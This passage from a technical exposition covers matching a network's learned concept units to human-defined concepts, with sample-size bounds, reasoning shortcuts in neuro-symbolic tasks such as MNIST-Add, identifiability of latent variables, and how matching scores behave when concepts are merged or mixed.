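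The sample must also be large enough to tell the concepts apart. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half of the time. Two of them can't be told apart in a sample of n examples if they always agree or always disagree, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. There are 190 pairs of concepts, so with n = 13 the chance that some pair is indistinguishable is below 5%. Thirteen random examples are usually enough, then, to pick the right solution out of 20! × 2²⁰ (about 2.6 × 10²⁴) possible solutions.

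Matching correlated concepts correctly takes more data. If only 1% of patients have bone spurs or a narrowed joint space but not both, it takes about 300 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing one of them.

### Noise and the gap to the second-best pairing

These small numbers hold only if the network and the annotators make no mistakes. Mistakes lower a true pair's score below 1, so a wrong pair can score higher by chance in a small sample. How much error the matching can tolerate depends on the gap between the best and the second-best pairing.

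In the knee matrix, the best pairing totals 2.35 and the second-best 1.90, a gap of 0.45. Suppose the matrix holds the true scores and each estimated score is off by less than ε. Each pairing's total is the sum of three scores, so it is off by less than 3ε, and the gap between two totals can shrink by less than 6ε. The best pairing therefore stays best if 6ε is at most 0.45, or ε at most 0.075. In general, with k concepts and a gap of Δ, errors below Δ/(2k) can't change the result.

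The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, where n is the number of annotated examples, so 0.075 is two standard errors when n is about 700. This figure is cautious because the errors rarely all go in the worst direction.

The error limit Δ/(2k) gets stricter as the number of concepts k grows, but the limit doesn't have to depend on k if each concept's own unit has the highest score in its row. If that score exceeds every other score in the row by at least γ, errors below γ/2 can't change which unit scores highest, so matching each concept to its highest-scoring unit still gives the true pairing. More concepts still mean more scores that could have an unusually large error, but this raises the required number of examples only logarithmically.

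### A guarantee with a sample size

Fokkema and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a theorem. They assume that an earlier stage has already learned disentangled units, and ask how many annotated examples it takes to match them to human concepts when the annotations are noisy. In their linear version, each concept is a weighted sum of features of its own unit, plus noise:

Gᵢ = wᵢ · φ(C_π(i)) + noise.

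The function φ turns a unit's output into p numbers, called features. In the simplest case, p = 1 and φ leaves the output unchanged. With more features, such as the pieces of a flexible curve, the model can also represent curved relationships. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Group Lasso regression predicts each concept from all the units together, instead of correlating it with one unit at a time. Its penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful unit to zero at once. The size of the weights that remain for unit j when predicting concept i becomes the similarity score S(i, j), and Hungarian matching on these scores gives the pairing. Because the units are fitted jointly, a unit that is correlated with the right one gets little weight if the right unit already explains the concept, even if its own correlation with the concept is high.

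The theorem says that, with high probability, each unit's estimated weights are close to the true ones. If the true weights are at least twice as large as this error, the right unit has the largest weights in its row. Fokkema and colleagues point out that the row-by-row choice and the matching then agree, and that the matching is there to guarantee a valid one-to-one pairing when some rows are wrong. For k concepts, the whole pairing is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of annotated examples is at least about

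n = 64 · c² · σ² · (p + √(8p · ln(k/δ)) + 8 · ln(k/δ)) / E²,

where E is half the size of the smallest true weights.

The constant c depends on how strongly the units are correlated. The theorem requires the correlation between any two units to be at most 1/(14a) for some a greater than 1, which means less than about 0.07. The limits are tighter for some pairs of features when p is larger. Under these conditions, c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), which is close to 1 if the units are almost uncorrelated and grows without limit as the correlations approach 1/14.

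Suppose there are 20 concepts, one feature per unit, a correlation of 0.9 between each concept and its unit, and an allowed failure probability of 5%. The formula then requires about 3,400 annotated examples if the units are uncorrelated, and about 66,000 if they have correlations of up to 1/28. Going from 20 to 40 concepts increases the number of examples by only 11%, because the number of concepts, k, appears only inside the logarithm.

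The limit on correlations is hard to meet in practice. It applies to the annotated sample itself, and with 196 examples the correlation between two independent units has a standard error of 1/14, so correlations in smaller samples will often exceed the limit by chance. Real concepts also tend to be related. For example, patients with bone spurs are more likely to have a narrowed joint space, so two units that represent these concepts well will also be correlated.

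Fokkema and colleagues have a second version, based on kernels, that can fit a much wider range of curves, including relationships that no fixed list of features can capture. Its guarantee is weaker. Under further technical conditions, the probability of finding the right pairing approaches 1 as the number of examples grows, but the theorem doesn't give a number of examples that would be enough.

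### Fewer labels than the theorem asks for

In Fokkema and colleagues' experiments, far smaller samples were enough. With 1,250 synthetic examples and 60 variables, errors stayed low even when the units were quite strongly correlated. They also tested units from several existing methods for learning hidden variables, including DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE. In the results below, DMS-VAE and iVAE learned from artificial time series with ten hidden variables, and CITRIS-VAE learned from rendered images of 3D objects. The table shows the average share of concepts matched to the wrong unit, for the linear regression method and for ordinary matching on Spearman correlations.

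| Units | Score | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE | Regression | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DMS-VAE | Spearman | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iVAE | Regression | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| CITRIS-VAE | Regression | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CITRIS-VAE | Spearman | 65% | 47% | 17% | 7% | 1% |

The choice of score mattered little for DMS-VAE but a lot for CITRIS-VAE, where Spearman matching still got 7% of the concepts wrong with 1,000 labels. This is probably partly because several variables in the image data are angles, such as the object's rotation and a colour's position on the colour wheel. A unit that encodes an angle may not rise or fall steadily with it, and Spearman correlation can miss such a relationship. The researchers also tried training a small neural network to predict the concepts from each unit and matching on its accuracy.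 This made no errors on the CITRIS-VAE units with 100 or more labels, but it took about 100 times as much computing time as their own method.

The quality of the units mattered even more. On the same time series, the regression method needed 20 labels for the DMS-VAE units and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the iVAE units. With 10,000 labels, a matched unit explained on average 77% of the variance of its concept for DMS-VAE and 28% for iVAE.

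For the time series, Fokkema and colleagues had no independent record of which unit represented which variable, so they treated the pairing with the highest Pearson correlations on the test set as the truth. An error of 0% therefore means that the annotated sample gave the same pairing as the test set. For iVAE, the two pairings agreed on every concept even though most of the variation in each concept was missing from its matched unit, so a pairing can be stable without being an exact correspondence.

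## When does training produce concepts that can be matched exactly?

A model trained on labels alone learns concepts that can be matched exactly to the ground-truth ones only if wrong concepts would make it predict some labels incorrectly, which depends on the task.

In MNIST-Add, a model that gets every sum right must have a different output for each digit. If its classifier gave the same output for a 3 and a 7, the inference layer would receive the same concepts for 3 + 2 and 7 + 2 and give the same answer to both, so at least one answer would be wrong. There are only ten outputs, so they are a relabelling of the ten digits, which matching can undo.

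In MNIST-SumParity, a model can get every label right without learning concepts that match the digits exactly. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even digit. For a 7 and a 2 it outputs 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, just like 7 + 2. This works for all 100 pairs of digits, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its parts. But five digits share each output, so no renaming of the outputs can separate a 7 from a 3.

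### Reasoning shortcuts and joint reasoning shortcuts

The parity classifier is a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) characterises such shortcuts as unintended optima, meaning solutions that training cannot improve on even though their concepts are wrong. In the report's notation, someone has fixed the inference layer to the correct rule β*, and the concept map α satisfies

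β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data,

although α(g) differs from g for some g.

Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can learn to switch on its "red light" unit for either one, and the car still stops whenever it should. The mistake matters if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians. Because the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, the car could drive on.

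The rule in this example treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so swapping the two names changes no decision. The swap exchanges "pedestrian only" and "red light only", and the labels can't distinguish between them. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, describe shortcuts in terms of such symmetries. Their method averages a model's concept predictions over all the symmetries, which here gives each of the two a probability of one half and leaves the driving decisions unchanged. This makes the model's uncertainty visible but doesn't show which reading is correct. Because a swap is reversible, it doesn't account for a network that merges the two concepts into one unit.

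When the model also learns the inference layer, Bortolotti and colleagues define a joint reasoning shortcut as a pair (α, β) that predicts every training label correctly but lacks the intended semantics. The intended semantics allow the learned concepts to differ from the ground-truth concepts only by reordering and invertible relabelling. In a joint reasoning shortcut, the concepts, the inference layer, or both may be wrong.

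One example uses parity data that contain no even digit followed by an odd one. A model can learn the parity of each digit and then subtract the second from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1 − 0 = 1, and two digits of the same parity give 0, so the model predicts every training label correctly. If it later sees a 2 followed by a 7, it computes 0 − 1 = −1, which isn't a valid label.

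Matching still works with some shortcuts. It can undo a swap of two digits, and wrong entries in the table don't affect it. It fails when α merges or mixes concepts.

### Counting the shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues work out how many shortcuts a task allows. They make two assumptions about the data:

- The input determines the concepts. A good enough network could read both digits from every image pair. An image that could be either a 1 or a 7 violates this.
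- The concepts determine the label. Two digits leave no doubt about their sum. But if doctors also took a patient's age into account when grading arthritis, concepts read from the X-ray would not be enough to determine the grade.

They also assume that the learned concepts have the same possible values as the true ones.

They then count *deterministic* solutions, in which α assigns one definite combination of concepts to each g, and β assigns one definite label to each combination. Their Theorem 3.5 gives the number of deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts as

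(number of pairs (α, β) with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data) − (number of pairs with the intended semantics).

In a small version of MNIST-SumParity with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the ways a classifier can get every label right are easy to count by hand. If the parity rule is fixed and one classifier reads both images, it gets every label right when it preserves the parity of every digit. It also does so when it flips the parity of every digit, because the two flips cancel in the sum.

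A classifier that preserves parity must output 1 for a 1, but can output either 0 or 2 for a 0, and either for a 2, which gives four classifiers. A classifier that flips parity must output 1 for both a 0 and a 2, but can output either 0 or 2 for a 1, which gives two more. If the two outputs can also be swapped, the total doubles from 6 to 12. One of these is the intended solution, and the other 11 are shortcuts.

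Now suppose the model also learns the table. The classifier must still separate 1 from the other two digits, but 0 and 2 may share a symbol. There are six ways to give every digit its own symbol. In each case the training data determine the whole table, so these solutions are intended. There are also six ways to give 0 and 2 the same symbol. Such a classifier uses only two symbols, and therefore only four of the nine table entries. Each of the other five can be "odd" or "even" without affecting any label, which allows 2⁵ = 32 tables per classifier. This gives 6 × 32 = 192 shortcuts, or 384 if the outputs may be swapped.

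Bortolotti and colleagues ran the count by computer for larger sets of digits, with approximate results in the harder cases:

| N | Shortcuts with the rule supplied | Shortcuts with the rule learned | Rule learned, ignoring unused table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.11 × 10⁵ | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.45 × 10¹¹ | 1.74 × 10⁴ |
| 8 | 2.62 × 10⁵ | 5.39 × 10²⁰ | 4.21 × 10⁶ |

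Bortolotti and colleagues describe N as the highest digit, but the numbers fit only if N is the number of digits. The hand count gives 11 and 384 for three digits, and the same method gives 63 for the digits 0 to 3 and 359 for the digits 0 to 4. So the row N = 4 covers the digits 0 to 3. Their main text mentions 64 shortcuts for the digits 0 to 4, but 64 is the number for 0 to 3 with the intended solution included. The later version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, repeats the 64 in its main text and renumbers the results, so Theorem 3.5 becomes Theorem 3.6.

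For all ten digits, the same calculation gives about 39 million shortcuts with the rule supplied and about 1.8 × 10³² with the rule learned. Most of this difference comes from table entries that the model never uses and that don't affect the concepts. At N = 8, ignoring the unused entries reduces the ratio between the two counts from about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 16.

With the rule supplied, 15 of the 63 shortcuts at N = 4 are also harmless for matching because they only rename or reorder the digits. This share shrinks quickly as the number of digits grows. With ten digits, only about one in 680 of the classifiers that fit the parity rule keeps all the digits apart. These counts don't measure how likely training is to find a shortcut, because training doesn't pick solutions at random.

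### What follows from a count of zero

Neural networks usually output probabilities, so a model could also blend several deterministic solutions, in infinitely many ways. Theorem 3.8 of Bortolotti and colleagues (Theorem 3.9 in the later version) makes it unnecessary to count these blends. If there are no deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts, every model that has the best possible likelihood and whose inference layer satisfies a condition called *extremality* has the intended semantics. Matching can then recover the model's concepts exactly, as long as they vary separately in the annotated data.

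Extremality means that hedging between concepts never pays. Take two combinations of concepts, c and c′, that lead to different labels. Let ω be the inference layer as it acts on probabilities, and give c a probability of λ and c′ a probability of 1 − λ. The condition is

highest label probability for the mixture < the larger of the highest label probabilities for c alone and for c′ alone.

The proof shows that a model isn't optimal if it blends the intended concept map with another one. Since there are no shortcuts, the other map must lead to a wrong label for some g in the training data. If the network outputs the intended concepts for some images of g and the other concepts for the rest, it mislabels the rest. If it instead divides its probability between the two on every image of g, then by extremality the correct label has a probability below 1.

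Without extremality, a model can predict every label correctly with too few symbols to match the true concepts. Suppose an MNIST-Add classifier uses only the symbols 0 and 1 for the ten digits, and assigns symbol 1 a probability of d/9 for each digit d. A flexible inference layer can recover the digit from this probability and compute every sum correctly. The deterministic count doesn't detect this because the probabilities, not the symbols, identify the digit.

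This example also shows why the inequality has to be strict. The first version of the paper has "≤" instead of "<". An inference layer that gives one label with certainty for every definite combination of concepts would always satisfy that weaker condition, even if it behaved as in this example. The later version and the proof use "<".

The condition holds for inference layers that weight the entries of a table by the concept probabilities, such as the standard one for MNIST-Add. If the network gives 60% to a digit combination that sums to 8 and 40% to one that sums to 9, the layer gives the sum 8 a probability of only 60%. The ordinary linear layer of a concept bottleneck model doesn't satisfy the condition in general, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it does when the weights make one label clearly dominant for every combination of concepts. Such a layer never reaches a probability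 of exactly 1, so it can only approach the optimum in the theorem.

### What it takes to reach zero

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a task has shortcuts depends on the rule, the coverage of the training data, the kind of network and the loss. If a network can process the whole input at once and also learns its inference layer, shortcuts always exist for two or more concepts. The concept map can be any invertible scrambling of the *combinations* of concepts, like the earlier one that replaced the left digit with the last digit of the sum. The inference layer can undo the scrambling and then apply the correct rule, so every label is right. There are 100! (about 10¹⁵⁸) ways to scramble the 100 pairs of digits, and only 26 trillion of them have the intended semantics.

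A network that reads both digit images together can misread the digits and still get every sum right, even when it is given the rule of addition. For example, it can read a 3 and a 5 as a 4 and a 4, or as any other pair with the sum 8. About 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ concept maps get every sum right. Only one of them remains if a single classifier reads each image separately, because two images of the digit d must have the sum 2d, so the classifier has to output d for each.

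Bortolotti and colleagues also rely on separate processing when they say that MNIST-Add has no shortcuts. But their proof of Theorem 3.8 allows any blend of concept maps, and a network that processes the images separately can't produce every blend. For MNIST-Add with a table as the inference layer, a direct argument fills this gap. If the model gives every correct sum probability 1, different digits, such as 3 and 7, can't share any symbol, even one with a small probability. So the ten digits need ten sets of symbols that don't overlap. With only ten symbols in total, each set contains exactly one, so the classifier must give that symbol probability 1.

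The number of shortcuts also depends on which concepts we choose as the ground truth. If we only want to know whether each digit is odd, the parity classifier is exactly right, and MNIST-SumParity has no shortcuts when the model processes each digit separately. Bortolotti and colleagues note in the later version that finer concepts can increase the number of shortcuts and coarser ones can reduce it.

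An extra term in the loss can rule out merging. For example, if the model has to reconstruct the input images from its concepts and some variables for handwriting style, it can't give a 3 and a 7 the same output, provided that the style variables don't encode the digit's identity. In theory, combining reconstruction with separate processing and training data that cover all pairs would remove every joint shortcut from MNIST-SumParity. Without separate processing, all the invertible scramblings would remain.

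A count of zero joint reasoning shortcuts is sufficient for exact matching, but not necessary. Suppose the MNIST-Add training data contain every pair of digits except two zeros. The classifier still has to keep all the digits apart, because any two of them appear next to some common third digit, so its concepts can be matched. But the table entry for two zeros can be anything, so the task has joint reasoning shortcuts. A positive count therefore means that something could go wrong, but we have to examine the task more closely to find out whether the concepts are affected.

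### Concepts on a continuous scale

Many concepts, such as the width of a joint space, vary continuously. For these concepts, researchers usually ask whether one can recover the hidden variables z from the data x = f(z) when f is an unknown invertible function. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether every model that perfectly fits the data recovers the same variables up to harmless changes.

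Without further assumptions, the answer is no, even if the hidden variables are independent. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that learns them can rotate them back before applying f, so it produces exactly the same data, and the true pair cannot be identified from any number of unlabelled examples. Each new variable has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each old one. All four scores in the similarity matrix are therefore equal, and the Hungarian algorithm's choice of pairing is arbitrary.

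If f were linear, we could escape this problem by requiring variables that aren't normally distributed. This doesn't help when f can be any smooth function, because a model can stretch each variable into a normal one, rotate them, and stretch the results back. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that independence alone leaves infinitely many solutions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for models that learn disentangled concepts without supervision. For any such model with independent factors, infinitely many others produce the same data from completely mixed factors.

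The invertible scramblings of the two digits are the discrete version of this problem. In both cases, the remedy is to add information or assumptions that rule out the mixtures. The rotated variables show how three common remedies work:

- **Auxiliary variables.** Suppose we also know when each example was recorded, and in some time window the variance of z₁ rises to 4 while that of z₂ stays at 1. Within that window, u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.6. A model whose variables must be independent in every window can no longer use them. Hyvärinen and Morioka's method for time series relies on changes of this kind.
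- **Interventions.** If an experimenter changes z₁ and leaves z₂ alone, both u₁ and u₂ change. A model in which each intervention may affect only one variable has to reject the rotation.
- **Sparsity.** Suppose one measurement depends only on z₁ and another only on z₂. Written in terms of u₁ and u₂, each measurement depends on both variables, so there are four dependencies instead of two. A preference for fewer dependencies selects the original variables.

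Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, combine class labels with sparsity and compare classes that involve different concepts. In their example, sharks are associated with "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles with "ocean" and "shell". They assume that the concepts are independent within each class and that the model uses no more links between classes and concepts than really exist. Under these assumptions and further technical conditions, comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each class from the other class's concepts.

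For sharks and turtles, this separates "shell" from the three shark concepts, and "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell". But "predator" and "sleek body" occur together, so the comparison doesn't rule out two units that each mix them. To separate them, we would need other animals, such as a predator without a sleek body and a sleek animal that isn't a predator. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the classes differ enough overall, every class-related concept is identifiable up to reordering and a separate transformation of each concept. If the classes don't differ enough, the result still holds for the concepts that the available comparisons can separate, which is useful when only some of a model's units need names.

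Learned concepts can be matched exactly if training guarantees that each unit is a continuous, invertible function of its own ground-truth concept. When the concept is a single number, such a function always rises or always falls, so the unit has an absolute Spearman correlation of 1 with its concept.

Other identifiability results assume that different parts of the observation are independent once we know the hidden variables. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this assumption is false. In its example, the hidden variable is whether a patient has lung cancer, and the observation is a chest X-ray. How deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease, and it affects many regions of the image, so those regions remain dependent on each other even among patients with the same disease state.

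They prove that what they call subspace identifiability still holds when the assumption is violated slightly. This means that the learned variables, as a group, are an invertible function of the true ones and contain no noise from breathing. For larger violations, they give an upper limit on the error, which grows with the violation.

Neither result is enough for one-to-one matching, because an invertible function of the whole group can still mix the variables, as the rotation does. To identify each variable separately, Li and colleagues also require the hidden variables to be independent and their effects on the observations to be sparse. They prove that each variable can be identified only when recovery is exact, and leave approximate recovery of individual variables to future work. If their assumptions hold only roughly, the theory limits the error for the group as a whole but doesn't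 guarantee that any particular unit has a clear match.

### Perfect optima and unlimited data

Theorem 3.8 applies to models with the best possible likelihood on the full distribution of images and labels. Zheng and colleagues likewise assume a model that reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, which maximum-likelihood training achieves only in the limit of infinitely many examples. Real models are trained on finite data and make some mistakes.

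A model can make few label mistakes and still have a large error in its concepts. Suppose 8s and 9s each make up 0.1% of the images in an MNIST-Add dataset. A classifier that merges them can get a sum wrong only when one of them appears, which happens in about 0.4% of pairs, and it can guess about half of those sums correctly. Its label accuracy is about 99.8% and the task has no shortcuts, but no matching can tell its 8s from its 9s.

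A model trained on finite data may learn the wrong concepts even if it makes no training errors. Suppose the rule of addition is fixed and each image appears in only one training pair. A network that memorises images can label one particular 3 and 5 as two 4s, since neither image appears in another pair. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the model is right for every possible pair of images, so each image of a 3 must also give correct sums with all the other digits.

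## What does the matching return when no exact correspondence exists?

The Hungarian algorithm assigns a unit to every concept, however low the scores are, so the list of pairs it returns doesn't show which matches are perfect and which are meaningless.

Take the two-digit model that outputs C₁ = (G₁ + G₂) mod 10 and C₂ = G₂. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally common, C₁ takes each of its ten values equally often whatever the left digit is, so on its own it carries no information about the left digit. It carries none about the right digit either. The normalised mutual information scores are:

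| | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left digit | 0 | 0 |
| Right digit | 0 | 1 |

The best pairing matches C₂ with the right digit. It matches C₁ with the left digit only because no other digit remains. Anyone who reads C₁ as the left digit will be correct one time in ten, however they rename its values.

The total is only 1 out of a possible 2, which indicates a problem, but a low total doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have merged values of a concept, mixed several concepts in each unit, or moved concepts between units from one example to the next.

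### Merged values

The parity model from MNIST-SumParity outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even digit, and never uses its other eight symbols. To name the symbols, a researcher correlates each statement "the digit is d" with each statement "the output is c". With ten equally common digits, "the digit is 7" is true for 10% of the images and "the output is 1" for 50%. Both are true for 10%, so the correlation is

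(0.10 − 0.10 × 0.50) / (√(0.10 × 0.90) × √(0.50 × 0.50)) = 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

The full table has only three different entries:

| | Output 0 | Output 1 | Outputs 2 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each even digit | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Each odd digit | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The zero correlations are a convention. An output that never occurs has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation is undefined. The researcher has to choose a value for it before running the algorithm.

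The best total is 0.67. It results whenever output 0 is matched to any of the five even digits and output 1 to any of the five odd ones, with the eight unused outputs matched to the remaining digits in any order. That makes 5 × 5 × 8! = 1,008,000 pairings with the same total. With absolute correlations, outputs 0 and 1 each score equally with every digit, so all 10! = 3,628,800 pairings tie.

Suppose that the algorithm pairs output 0 with the digit 4 and output 1 with the digit 7. The model then gets every 4 and every 7 right and everything else wrong, so its accuracy is 0.20. Researchers often report the macro-F1 score too. For each digit, F1 combines precision (the share of images called 4 that are 4s) and recall (the share of 4s that the model calls 4):

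F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the digit 4, the precision is 1/5 and the recall is 1, so F1 is 0.33. The digit 7 has the same F1, and the other eight digits have 0. The macro-F1, which is the average over the ten digits, is 0.067. Bortolotti and colleagues measured almost exactly these values, 0.20 and 0.07, for Deep Symbolic Learning on this task.

All 1,008,000 pairings lead to the same two scores, so one can't tell from the scores that the names are arbitrary. With absolute correlations, the scores also depend on which of the tied pairings the software happens to return. The accuracy is 0.20 for 28% of the pairings, 0.10 for 44% and 0 for the other 28%.

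Digits are never equally common in real test data, and small differences in frequency break some of the ties. The correlation of a digit with its output rises with the digit's frequency, so the algorithm names each symbol after the most common digit that produces it. In the standard MNIST test set, the most common even digit is 2 and the most common odd digit is 1, so the algorithm would name the two symbols "2" and "1", even though the network does not distinguish a 2 from a 4.

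The arbitrary names also distort the score of the inference layer, because researchers use them to translate the annotated digits. Of the 100 digit pairs, only the four that combine the two matched digits translate to table entries that the model uses. The other 96 translate to entries that training never changed. If those entries hold "odd" or "even" at random, the table is correct for about 4 + 48 = 52% of the pairs, although the same model makes no mistakes on real images.

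Even after the merging, each output carries information about the digit in its own image and none about the other digit. The pairing of outputs with digits is therefore unique and correct, and only the names of the values are meaningless.

Marconato and colleagues describe a simple measure of merging called concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − (number of outputs that occur) / (number of possible outputs).

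For the parity model, collapse is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. As they point out, the measure can't detect a model that swaps two digits without merging any. It also counts an output even if only one image produces it. If the parity model sent one stray image to each of its eight unused symbols, its collapse would drop from 0.80 to 0, although the model would have barely changed.

### Mixed concepts

A 45-degree rotation turns two independent factors z₁ and z₂ into two units, their scaled sum u₁ and scaled difference u₂. Both ways of pairing units with factors then tie at an MCC of 0.71, even though rotating the units back recovers both factors exactly.

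With more factors the scores get lower. Four independent factors with equal variance can be mixed with equal weights:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)/2

u₃ = (z₁ − z₂ + z₃ − z₄)/2

u₄ = (z₁ − z₂ − z₃ + z₄)/2.

Each unit has an absolute correlation of 0.5 with each factor, so all 24 pairings have a total of 2 and an MCC of 0.5. We can again recover every factor exactly. For instance, half the sum of the four units is z₁. The same construction works for k factors when k is 8, 16 or any higher power of two, and the MCC is 1/√k. With 64 factors the MCC is 0.125, which most people would take for failure, even though we can still recover every factor exactly from the units.

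These figures assume that the factors are independent. Joshi and colleagues show that the MCC of a linearly mixed encoder can approach 1 if the factors are strongly correlated, even though the encoder stays the same.

Smaller rotations don't produce ties. At 30 degrees, each unit has a correlation of 0.87 with one factor and 0.50 with the other, so the algorithm returns a unique pairing. The pairs are the same as they would be without any rotation, even though a quarter of each unit's variance comes from the factor it isn't paired with.

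Some mixtures stay within a group of related concepts. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, describe images of two balls, each with a horizontal and a vertical position. They study models that rebuild an image as a sum of separate parts, and give conditions under which such a model keeps the balls apart but may describe each ball's position along different axes. Suppose that the four coordinates are independent with equal variance, and that the model has rotated each ball's axes by 45 degrees. The absolute correlations are then:

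| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball 1, horizontal | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball 1, vertical | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball 2, horizontal | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ball 2, vertical | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Four of the 24 pairings tie for the best total, and all four assign units 1 and 2 to the first ball. "Ball 1" is therefore a reliable name for those two units, but "horizontal" and "vertical" are not. Seeing this requires comparing the tied pairings, and the software returns only one of them.

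Estimated correlations can hide such ties, because they are almost never exactly equal. With the two-factor rotation, the pairing of u₁ with z₁ may score higher in one test sample, 1.42 to 1.40, and lower by a similar margin in another. Two independent samples lead to the same pairing only half the time.

A researcher can measure the gap between the best matching and the second-best by forbidding one of the chosen pairs, running the algorithm again, and repeating this for each of the k pairs. Any other matching lacks at least one of the chosen pairs, so the highest of the k new totals is the second-best total. If the second-best total equals the original, or differs from it by less than the sampling error, the data don't determine the matching.

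### Concepts that trade places

A model can also represent each concept in a single unit at any given moment, but not always in the same one. Suppose that on X-rays of left knees, unit 1 detects bone spurs and unit 2 a narrowed joint space, and that on X-rays of right knees the two units trade places. Unit 3 registers whether the knee is a right knee. Let all three concepts be independent and true half of the time. Unit 1 then agrees perfectly with bone spurs on left knees and is unrelated to them on right knees, which gives a correlation of 0.5 overall:

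| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right knee | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two pairings tie with a total of 2 and an MCC of 0.67. Whichever the algorithm returns, units 1 and 2 agree with their assigned concepts in 75% of cases, because they are always right for one kind of knee and right half the time by chance for the other. Someone who looks at unit 3 first can read all three concepts without error.

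If only 10% of the knees are right knees, the correlations of 0.5 become 0.9 and 0.1. The pairing is now unique and the MCC is 0.93, but the names of units 1 and 2 are still swapped for every right knee.

Lachapelle and colleagues distinguish between local and global disentanglement. Under the local version, each unit (or group of units) depends on a single concept (or group of concepts) near any given data point, but the pairing may differ between regions of the data. For continuous concepts, a smooth and invertible map can't switch its pairing within a connected region, because it would have to pass through a point where a unit depends on two concepts or on none, and local disentanglement excludes both. Switching therefore requires a gap in the data, such as the one between left and right knees, which have no intermediate cases.

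### Which failures can be undone

A low matching score may mean that information is gone or only that it is spread over several units. Conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the true concepts that remains for someone who knows the values of all the units, separates the two cases:

H(G | C) = −Σ p(g, c) · log₂ p(g | c),

where the sum runs over all combinations of true and learned values. It is zero exactly when the learned values together determine the true ones. In that case the failure is lossless. If it is above zero, the failure is lossy, and no later step that uses only C can reduce it, because processing C can't add information about G.

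| Model | Uncertainty before, H(G) | Uncertainty after, H(G \| C) |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, parity only | 3.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| One digit, 8s and 9s merged | 3.32 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Two digits, C₁ = (G₁ + G₂) mod 10, C₂ = G₂ | 6.64 bits | 0 |
| Two knee concepts that trade places, with unit 3 | 2 bits | 0 |
| Two knee concepts that trade places, without unit 3 | 2 bits | 0.5 bits |

In the last row, the loss comes from patients who have only one of the two conditions. If units 1 and 2 are both active, the patient has both conditions, whatever the side. If only unit 1 is active, we can't tell which condition it represents.

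If a network gives all images of the same digit the same symbol, no method can get a higher accuracy from its outputs than the Hungarian matching does. When the output is 1, the best guess is any one of the five odd digits, which is right a fifth of the time. The Hungarian algorithm makes such a guess for each symbol the network uses, so the 20% accuracy is due to the network rather than the matching method.

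When the failure is lossless, a joint decoder, a function that takes all the units at once and returns the concepts, can recover everything. The number of annotated examples it needs depends on how much we know about the form of the mixture. If we know that the mixture is linear, as in the four-factor example, five suitable examples without noise are enough to determine it, including any constant offsets. If it could be any invertible scrambling of the 100 digit pairs, the decoder is a lookup table, and we need to see 99 pairs before the last follows by elimination. An exact correspondence for two digits needs only ten annotated pairs. For three digits, an arbitrary invertible scrambling requires 999 annotated examples.

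Conditional entropy is also hard to estimate. With 20 yes-or-no units, there are about a million possible combinations of outputs. If the outputs are spread evenly over these combinations, 300 annotated patients will usually all have different ones. Each combination then appears to determine its patient's concepts, so the estimate of H(G | C) is zero even if the units are pure noise. To show that a failure is lossless, a researcher has to fit a decoder on some of the annotated examples and test it on others.

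Even with a successful decoder, the model is harder to read. The explanation "unit 1 was active" no longer refers to one concept, and corrections are more complicated. To raise z₁ by 1 in the rotated model without changing z₂, a user must raise both units by 0.71. In the model with the sum modulo 10, changing the right digit from 3 to 4 requires adding 1 to both C₁ and C₂, while changing the left digit affects only C₁. A decoder can calculate these changes, but the user has to trust the decoder as well as the model.

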